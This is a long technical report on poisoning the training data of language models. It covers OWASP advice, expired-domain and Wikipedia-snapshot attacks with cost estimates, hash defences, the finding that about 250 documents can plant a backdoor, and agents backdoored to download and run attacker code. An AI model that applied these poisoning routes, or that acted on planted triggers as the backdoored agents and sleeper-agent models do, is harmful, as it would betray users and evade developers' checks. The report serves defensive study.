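# Defending language models against poisoned training data, and the limits of checking closed providers

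## What data poisoning is, and what each user of a model can inspect

Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. This report covers the poisoning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write from very large collections of text. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, ranks the risks for people who build applications on these models. Its entry on poisoning, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, classes it as an attack on integrity, meaning that the attacker corrupts what a model has learned and need not steal anything from it. Poisoning differs from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text that a finished model reads. According to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, the effect of an injected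 instruction typically ends with the session, while poisoned data keeps affecting every user until someone cleans the data or retrains the model.

The usual defences are to verify and filter data before training, to keep facts in a document store that the model consults, and to check answers against something outside the model. Users can apply only the defences that suit the parts of the system they can access. A company that sends questions to a model at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot filter text the provider has already collected and used for training. A company that downloads a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek cannot filter the training text either, because it gets only the finished model.

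### How a language model is made, and where other people's text gets in

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and many of the opinions in the text. Most of that text comes from the web. *Winter Soldier*, a paper on poisoning during pretraining, describes the sources as diverse and difficult to curate.

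Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or leave a comment can add text to the data used at this stage without breaking into anything. An attacker may need only a small amount of text. Vectra AI cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when triggered.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs requests with good answers, which may come from hired writers, public collections, other models or users' conversations. A company that later adapts the model to its own business adds examples from its own files, and outsiders wrote some of those too, such as customers' emails.

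Training on human preferences usually comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, without a second model. An attacker at this stage could teach the model to prefer worse answers by swapping the marks on existing pairs, without writing any text.

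Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that each stage after pretraining draws on different sources, any of which may be untrustworthy. A developer who has carefully checked the fine-tuning examples therefore still doesn't know whether the preference data is poisoned.

Outside text also reaches a model after training, through the documents that an application fetches for it and through the tools and stored notes of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Vectra AI counts both as further stages at which poisoning can occur. Poisoning at these stages does not change the model's weights, so an operator who finds the planted text can delete it without retraining the model. Anyone can publish text on the public web, but an attacker ordinarily needs a stolen credential, an overly broad permission or an insider to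 alter a company's internal dataset or document store.

### What attackers want, and why test scores can miss it

Some attackers want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a circumstance like a date. Others want a constant bias, so that the model recommends one product, or repeats one false medical claim, to everybody who asks about the subject. Still others want general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give label flipping as an example of degradation. The attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples, which lowers overall performance. According to the paper, a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact.

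Developers measure models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that the model gets right. General degradation lowers that share, so the developer has a good chance of noticing it before release. A backdoor does not lower it unless the trigger happens to occur in the questions. Testers who do not know the trigger can try only likely candidates, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible phrases of three tokens. OWASP gives the same reason for calling backdoors hard to test for.

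A bias on a narrow subject needs no trigger, but it can still have little effect on a model's average benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and a clean model answers 80 per cent of them correctly. Five of the questions touch the subject the attacker has corrupted, and the poisoned model gets all five wrong. Its score falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, while the sampling error of the score, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), is 0.4 points, eight times as large. Vectra AI reports a similar result from a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, in which deliberately poisoned medical models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks while producing more harmful answers. A test written for the corrupted subject would be much more likely to reveal the bias, but the tester has to think of the subject first.

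### Retrieval, grounding and reflection

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program splits documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It stores the embeddings in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the program converts the question too, fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers using both these passages and what it learned in training.

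Grounding means tying an answer to an outside source that someone can check it against. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to supply the source, but a model can ignore or misreport the retrieved passage, so a person or program still has to compare the answer with it. That comparison shows only whether the answer agrees with the source, so a grounded answer can still be false if the source is false.

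In reflection, the model examines its own answer or reasoning before anyone uses the answer. Typically the application sends the draft back to the model and asks it to look for mistakes. This costs little and requires only ordinary query access. But if the same weights are used to review the draft without new information, there is an obvious reason to doubt that the review will catch a falsehood the model learned as fact.

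### Who can inspect what

In the table, "training data" means the data used to train the original model, and "own added data" means examples the user supplies for further training.

| User | Training data | Weights | Own added data | Retrieved documents | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Yes, though not by reading all of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tunes open weights | Only if the developer published it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
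| Fine-tunes through a closed provider's service | No | No | Yes | Yes, in a store the customer runs | Yes |
| Only sends queries | No | No | None to inspect | Yes, in a store the customer runs; with the provider's own search, only what the service displays | Yes |

An organisation that trains its own model can open any document in the training set, but *Weaponising Generative AI Through Data Poisoning* says poisoning is hard to detect because the volume of data is enormous and the changes are subtle. Reading the documents may also not reveal what the model will learn from them. In the *Winter Soldier* experiments, a model learned secret replies to secret prompts although neither appeared in the training text, and fewer than 0.005 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. The organisation also has to protect its own data pipeline, which OWASP's *Development-time threats* calls a new attack surface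 because data engineering typically happens outside the environment in which a company develops its ordinary applications.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, but its developer can still keep every training document private, as DeepSeek does. The model may reproduce some passages word for word, but the weights that training produced contain no list of the documents and no record of what the model learned from each one. Training data is open only if someone publishes it separately, as with the Pile, a pretraining collection that outsiders can examine.

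Having the weights still makes some defences possible. Li and colleagues sort the defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, a defender looks for suspicious examples and removes them, which requires the training set. During training, the defender can favour reliable examples or limit the influence of bad ones. After training, a defender with the weights and a small set of clean examples can try to detect a poisoned model, identify inputs that contain a trigger, or restore the model's normal behaviour. Someone who fine-tunes open weights can attempt all of these post-training defences, but someone with only query access, which Li and colleagues call black-box access, lacks the materials for any of them. Their list summarises work on models that handle a single medium, such as text or images, and it does not prove that queries can never expose a backdoor.

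Fine-tuning open weights on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors already in them. Vectra AI cites *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic paper in which backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). Adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the backdoor more effectively. A downloaded model file can also carry malware that runs when someone loads it. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer described a model repository that had topped the trending list on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while its loader installed a password-stealing program. Clean training data would not have prevented this attack, because it came through the loader.

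A customer who fine-tunes through a closed provider's service uploads examples, and the provider trains and hosts the resulting model. The customer can check every example it uploaded, but not what the model learned earlier. But it can ask the original model and the fine-tuned version the same questions. If both misbehave in the same way, the customer's examples are probably not the cause.

### What OWASP advises, and what a customer can do

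OWASP published a new edition of its list in August 2026 and moved poisoning from fourth place to fifth (OWASP, 2026). The entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary. Vectra AI quotes a sentence from the entry that covers an "unsafe process" as well as a deliberate adversary, and "model artifacts" as well as data.

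The lower rank is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third, which moved the two entries below it down by one. The ranking is also based three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on recorded incidents. Invicti says those incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which don't include backdoors that nobody has discovered.

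The 2025 entry recommends ten measures without separating those for developers from those for customers. A customer of a closed provider cannot carry out some of them. The customer cannot trace where the pretraining text came from, verify that the text is legitimate, or monitor the loss, a running measure of prediction error, for signs of poisoning during training. For these checks, the customer depends on what the provider discloses.

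A customer can apply several of the measures to data that it adds itself. Before uploading examples for fine-tuning, it can vet the vendors who supplied them and record where each example came from and how it has been changed since. OWASP suggests keeping this inventory in a format such as CycloneDX or an ML-BOM (a bill of materials for machine learning). The customer can also keep successive versions of the dataset, compare them to detect tampering, and run software that flags outliers. OWASP also recommends fine-tuning on datasets specific to each use. A customer can do that where the provider offers fine-tuning, but it must then vet each additional dataset.

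Without the provider's help, a customer can compare the running application's outputs with trusted sources, set thresholds that flag anomalous answers, and restrict which data sources the model can reach. It can also hire a red team to attack the system and find its weaknesses, though the team will find an ever-present bias more readily than a backdoor whose trigger it has to guess. Federated learning is a way of training one model across many participants' machines, so it is puzzling that OWASP lists it as an adversarial technique for testing robustness. Vectra AI describes how a participant can poison the model by submitting malicious updates.

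Any customer that runs its own application can follow OWASP's advice to store user-supplied information in a vector database, which lets the company adjust the information without retraining the model. If a document turns out to be false, the company can delete it, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. An attacker who gains write access benefits from the same speed, because a planted document can affect the answer to the next question that retrieves it. OWASP's list has a separate entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and OWASP calls the risks for RAG systems significant.

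A customer can also adopt RAG and grounding. OWASP lists them among its defences against poisoning, but recommends them specifically to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model makes confidently. Li and colleagues regard hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with no attacker involved. A retrieved document may correct a planted falsehood if the document store covers the subject and the model follows the document. It is less clear how retrieval would help against a backdoor that inserts a security flaw into program code whenever the trigger appears.

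## Web datasets that changed after they were listed: hashes and snapshots

OWASP advises developers to record where data came from and to compare successive versions. Comparing versions requires an original, which developers did not have for many large web datasets. Most researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training set, and studied how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get chosen content into a dataset that people use. They found two ways to do so, both of which exploit the time between one person choosing a web page for a dataset and another training on it.

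### Lists of links and scheduled copies

Many large datasets of captioned images contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise privacy or copyright problems. LAION-5B, the best-known of these, has more than 5.85 billion entries and provides only links to the images, according to LAION (2023), the non-profit that made it. To train on such a dataset, developers run a program that downloads whatever is at each address that day.

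The file at a listed address may no longer be the one the maintainer saw. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can take over the name and serve a different picture from the old address. The caption stays the same because it is stored in the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later downloader get different views of the same address.

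They studied ten such datasets and priced the expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images. With $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01 to 0.8 per cent, depending on the dataset. Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the links.

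The attack needed far smaller shares than these. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, or about 0.00025 per cent of the dataset per target, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. For six of the ten targets, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the researchers wanted. In a second test, they made a safety filter reject about nine in ten of the harmless pictures they targeted. This was one training run with few targets, on a model that does not write text, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

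To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought some of the expired domains, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, whose owner was serving advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. The search of LAION-400M was less thorough, because nobody had kept the original files and they could inspect only a sample of the domains.

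The second weakness is in the snapshots that some sites publish of their own content. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and offers complete snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the vandalised text stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker who can predict when the program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

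The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The estimate combines the error in predicting when an article would be copied with 18 months of records on how fast editors reverted changes. The researchers made no edits themselves. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2.

The 6.5 per cent figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot, and it does not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive addresses. At that rate, planting 250 documents, the number that sufficed in the pretraining experiment cited by Vectra AI, would take about 3,850 edits (250 / 0.065). Wikipedia would probably notice thousands of malicious edits within a day. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a few articles on one narrow subject would be much harder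 to spot, and could try again at the next snapshot.

### How a hash exposes a changed file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommend, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

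To protect a list of links, the maintainer downloads each file when adding it to the list, computes its hash, and publishes the hash beside the link. A developer who later downloads a file from the same address computes its hash and keeps the file only if the two hashes match. A new owner of the domain can serve a different picture but cannot change the hash in the maintainer's list, so the substituted picture fails the check.

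Carlini and colleagues call this perfect protection against split-view poisoning, which is true if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took over the address, nobody has tampered with the list, and the developer's program checks the hash. The last condition failed for PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of face photographs. Both already came with hashes, but nearly all of the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes.

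The main drawback of checking hashes is that it also rejects images with harmless changes. A hash depends on every byte of the file, so the match breaks when a website compresses, crops or resizes an image. The researchers measured this effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A developer who discarded every mismatch would have lost 1.8 million available images. Nearly all of those were presumably harmless, since the search for past attacks on this dataset had found none.

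A hash mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Some maintainers prefer a perceptual hash, designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M came with one. This keeps many of the harmless images in the dataset, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing would not meaningfully prevent their attack. They did not find a check that both tolerates ordinary editing and resists forgery.

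### Snapshots that are harder to time

Hashes do not protect against vandalised text in Wikipedia snapshots, because the text is part of the official file that everyone downloads. The defence is to require an attacker's edit to survive longer before it can enter the snapshot.

One method is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia. If the copying program reaches each article at a random moment within 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10 per cent chance (2.5/24) of being copied. Carlini and colleagues therefore say the method would protect 89.5 per cent of articles. That figure does not show how much Wikipedia would gain, because the 10 per cent comes from an average, while the 6.5 per cent estimate for the existing schedule is a deliberately cautious lower bound. The apparent increase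 from 6.5 to 10 per cent therefore does not show that randomising makes matters worse. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

The researchers regard a delay as the more comprehensive defence. Wikipedia would take a snapshot, hold it back while trusted moderators make corrections, and then release the corrected version. It would apply only those moderators' corrections, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. In the researchers' data, extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors revert from 50 to 90 per cent.

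Moderators watch some articles less closely than others, so neglected articles and small language editions would get less protection. A delay only gives people time to notice a bad edit, so an extra day makes little difference if the edit looks correct to a human reader.

### What maintainers adopted, and what governments advise

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness. Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual Captions 12M and four of LAION's lists now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought.

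Reviewers at a security conference objected that the paper's attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted the paper. They also conceded that maintainers had a reason to leave hashes out. LAION-400M's makers had made them optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

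The tools still reflect that preference. As of October 2026, the Python Package Index (PyPI) page for the downloader *img2dataset* lists hash verification as off by default. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, but compares it with the hash in the list only if the user asks. The page recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good. Its example uses MD5, an older hash function for which two different files can be made to have the same hash. An attacker who had supplied the original image could in principle exploit that, so SHA-256 is the better choice wherever the list provides it.

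Developers still use lists of links. The Hugging Face page where LAION offers the English part of its current collection recorded 4,269 downloads in a month in mid-2026. The counter doesn't show how many users fetched the images or checked the hashes.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem before the paper came out. It was apparently still unsolved two years later, since *AI Data Security* (2025), official guidance from May of that year, describes Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times. The US National Security Agency produced the guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review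 it.

The agencies adopted both of the paper's defences. They advise maintainers to publish a hash for every file, and developers to check each file at download and discard those that fail. They want collectors such as Wikipedia to randomise the order of their snapshots and to hold them for review. They also repeat the 6.5 per cent estimate, but omit the researchers' warning that bans and editing limits would probably keep an attacker below that figure.

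The guidance also goes beyond the paper in two ways. The agencies advise maintainers to re-download their data periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. If maintainers reviewed the flagged files and published new hashes for the good ones, developers could recover many of the images that a strict check discards, although somebody would have to pay for reviewing millions of them. The agencies also recommend digital signatures on datasets and on every later revision. A hash protects a file only as long as nobody can replace both the file and the hash. With a signature, a developer can check that the list comes from the maintainer, because an attacker cannot produce a valid signature without the maintainer's secret key.

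Organisations that use a finished model have no files to check. The NSA and its partners tell them to obtain assurances from the model's developer about its data and sources, and to be cautious with any model that comes without them. The customer has to rely on the developer's word, because they cannot repeat the check behind it. Cryptographic commitments to a whole training set, which a later section covers, are meant to improve on such assurances.

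### Harmful from the start

These defences apply to only part of the data used to train language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining collection. About 97 per cent come from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the public web. Wikipedia's small share is only partly reassuring, because the 250-document result suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their proportion.

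The agencies say Common Crawl has no original curated version to which anyone could attach a hash. A developer can hash the crawl files after collection to detect later tampering. But no one had read the pages when the crawler saved them, so if a page was already poisoned, its hash will match the poisoned page. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them. They advise organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it for now.

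In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION's databases store a hash of each image file beside its address. The hash can be used to check whether an image is the one LAION listed, but not whether LAION should have listed it.

Hashes did help with the clean-up, but in a different way. Child-protection organisations gave LAION lists of hashes and links for material they had already identified, and LAION compared its own entries with them (LAION, 2024). According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, LAION removed 2,236 links before reissuing the collection as Re-LAION-5B. People with older copies can use the new version to find and delete the same entries. This method works only for files that somebody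 has already recognised as harmful, so developers have to filter by content to keep out a newly made poisoned picture or false paragraph.

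## Comments on public web pages: what filters on pretraining data remove

The fewer poisoned documents it takes to harm a model, the more thorough a content filter has to be. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training text, for example 0.1 per cent. If that were right, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption, and the 250-document figure that Vectra AI cites comes from their experiment.

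### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added poisoned documents to the training text to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. In 36 of the runs, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching the amount of text to the size of the model. In the other 36, all on the two smallest model sizes, they used half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text and ran every combination with three random seeds.

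The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the models did not learn the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, with no visible protective effect.

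The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in the team's smaller experiments. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with documents that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples changed language in a similar share of triggered texts. When the team fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

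The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked. Fewer than 750 never installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded only from about 1,000.

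Gibberish suited Souly and colleagues' experiments because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns such a model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its attack success rate fell slowly, at different speeds in the three cases. They also did not establish whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and they trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

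### What theory adds

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how the effect of poison changes with its share of the data. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, a model small enough to solve exactly. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the points in one class and gives them the wrong label. Seddik and Seddik study how strong the trigger has to be as π shrinks.

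The required trigger strength depends on whether the model learns its own features, the internal quantities from which it computes an answer. If the features are fixed in advance, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model learns its features from the data, as large networks do, it can develop one that detects the trigger. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction in poison requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes in proportion to π², which is negligible when π is a few millionths.

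This agrees with the direction of the experimental result but does not explain why a constant number of documents is enough. The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 between the 600-million and the 13-billion-parameter models. The formula would still require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong (22^(1/4)), but Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poison throughout. It is also unclear what trigger "strength" would mean for a phrase in a text. Seddik and Seddik checked their theory on synthetic data and small image collections.

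Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how poison degrades a model's performance on clean text, which a developer could monitor. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C is a constant. The measured values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, whereas a would generally be 2 if the training objective depended smoothly on ε near a well-defined optimum. They suggest that this is because rare examples carry much of the information in the data, and limited training time leaves part of it unlearned.

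They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do and did not measure attack success, so their work does not test the 250-document result. They also warn that the law may not extend to arbitrarily small shares, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much 250 documents would raise perplexity. Any positive exponent still implies that a smaller share of poison raises perplexity less.

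### From a comment box to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but an outsider first has to get text through the developer's collection and cleaning. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages would get through. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that a planted comment survives text extraction, and that the resulting document passes the filters. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved pages from Common Crawl and ran those pages through the published cleaning steps for Dolma 3.

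| Stage | What it checks or does | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the page | Signs of a comment system | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | Drops menus, boilerplate and other text outside the main content | 71.9% |
| Heuristic filters | Blocked addresses, length of documents and words, symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filters | Probability that the text is English; common English words | 40.4% |
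| Quality filter | A classifier's score, compared with a threshold for the topic | 47.1% |
| All stages together | | 0.13% |

Each percentage is a share of what was left after the previous stage. The first comes from 181,857 sampled pages. The three kinds of filter together let through 5.5 per cent (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471), and the whole chain leaves about 0.13 per cent (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). Graf and colleagues give the figure as 0.15 per cent in the introduction to their paper.

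The heuristic filters are simple rules that remove pages unlikely to contain useful prose, such as those made up mostly of symbols or repeated text. The language filter keeps a page only if the estimated probability that it is in English is above 0.65 and it contains at least two common words such as "the". It therefore removes a planted comment on a French blog, but the comment could well remain in a dataset for a French model. The quality filter is a small text classifier. Developers usually train such classifiers on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value, neither of which measures whether a statement is true. The pipeline also removes duplicate documents, but this made no difference to whether planted comments survived.

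Developers did not design any of these steps to detect poison, and the filters score each document as a whole. The planted text averaged 37.5 words, so a well-written article still scores as one with a false comment under it. In one example from Graf and colleagues, a page with a false claim about physics scored almost 300 times the quality threshold. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5 per cent, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate.

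The filters removed 94.5 per cent of the planted comments that reached them, but mostly for reasons such as the page's layout or language. An attacker can compensate by posting more. Once a comment is on a page in the crawl, it has about a 4 per cent chance of reaching the training set (0.719 × 0.055), so an attacker would need about 6,300 published comments to get 250 poisoned documents into it. That is more than the 3,850 edits needed for the same number of poisoned Wikipedia articles, but the attacker could spread the comments over thousands of sites whose moderators have no contact with each other. Graf and colleagues' estimate is higher, at 100,000 to 1 million pages, because they count attempts on all kinds of pages, including those with no comments.

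They also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of Dolma 3. The comparison shows how much of the data is exposed, but to reach that share an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page, which means 34 million comments for a crawl of a billion pages.

The estimate probably overstates how easy the attack would be. It assumes the attacker could comment on every page with a comment system, but in a separate count only about 23 per cent of such pages accepted comments without an account. A saved page also does not show whether the site's spam filter would have blocked the comment, and the attack only works if a crawler visits again after the comment goes up. The filters come from one open pipeline. OpenAI and Anthropic may remove more or less, and outsiders cannot run this test on their private pipelines.

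### Rewritten pages and advertisements

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether poison survives this, Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents. In documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7 per cent, but the harmful answers in 70 per cent. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent.

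At these rates, about 3 of 250 documents would still contain gibberish after rewriting, and 163 would still contain the false claim. Rewriting would therefore probably have stopped the backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, provided the developer trained only on the rewritten text. It protects much less against propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning whether or not it is true.

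Advertisements were a poor route into training data. Graf and colleagues looked at more than a million advertising slots in saved Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, because an ad network fills them only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The 5.6 per cent of slots that contained text held only automatic suggestions from Google or stray program code.

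This protection is a side effect of how ad networks deliver ads. It does not cover sponsored articles or ads that a publisher writes into its own pages, which the researchers did not test.

### What clean fine-tuning leaves behind

Poison that reaches the training set can change the finished model's preferences, though it may also have no effect. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave the higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice. For the largest model, this share rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent when 0.1 per cent of tokens were poisoned, and to 63.7 per cent when 0.001 per cent were.

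The 0.13 per cent above counts documents, so it is not directly comparable with these shares. A 37.5-word comment makes up 5 per cent of a 750-word page, so poisoning 0.13 per cent of such pages corrupts only about 0.0065 per cent of the text. The closest share tested was 0.01 per cent, at which the largest model reached 71.2 per cent.

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the bias, and it removed more in larger models. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift that pretraining had produced, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The 1.3-billion-parameter model still differed from a clean model by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

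Defenders fared much worse against a backdoor in an AI agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1 per cent. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using three more stages of training, all on clean data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

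In the most successful version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. After all the clean training, the largest model produced the malicious command for 50.9 per cent of test requests in a single attempt, and for 92.7 per cent at least once in 32 attempts. The 32-attempt rate is a sensible measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once among many users. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rates were 1.8 per cent for one attempt and 10.5 per cent over 32.

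Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. After the full training, their scores for writing terminal commands were also close to the clean model's. Without a trigger, the malicious command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

Here larger models were more vulnerable. The rate over 32 attempts rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 at 1.7 billion and 92.7 at 4 billion. The single-attempt rate also rose, from 0.7 to 50.9 per cent, so the generous way of counting does not explain the increase. This seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning removes more of a planted preference from larger models.

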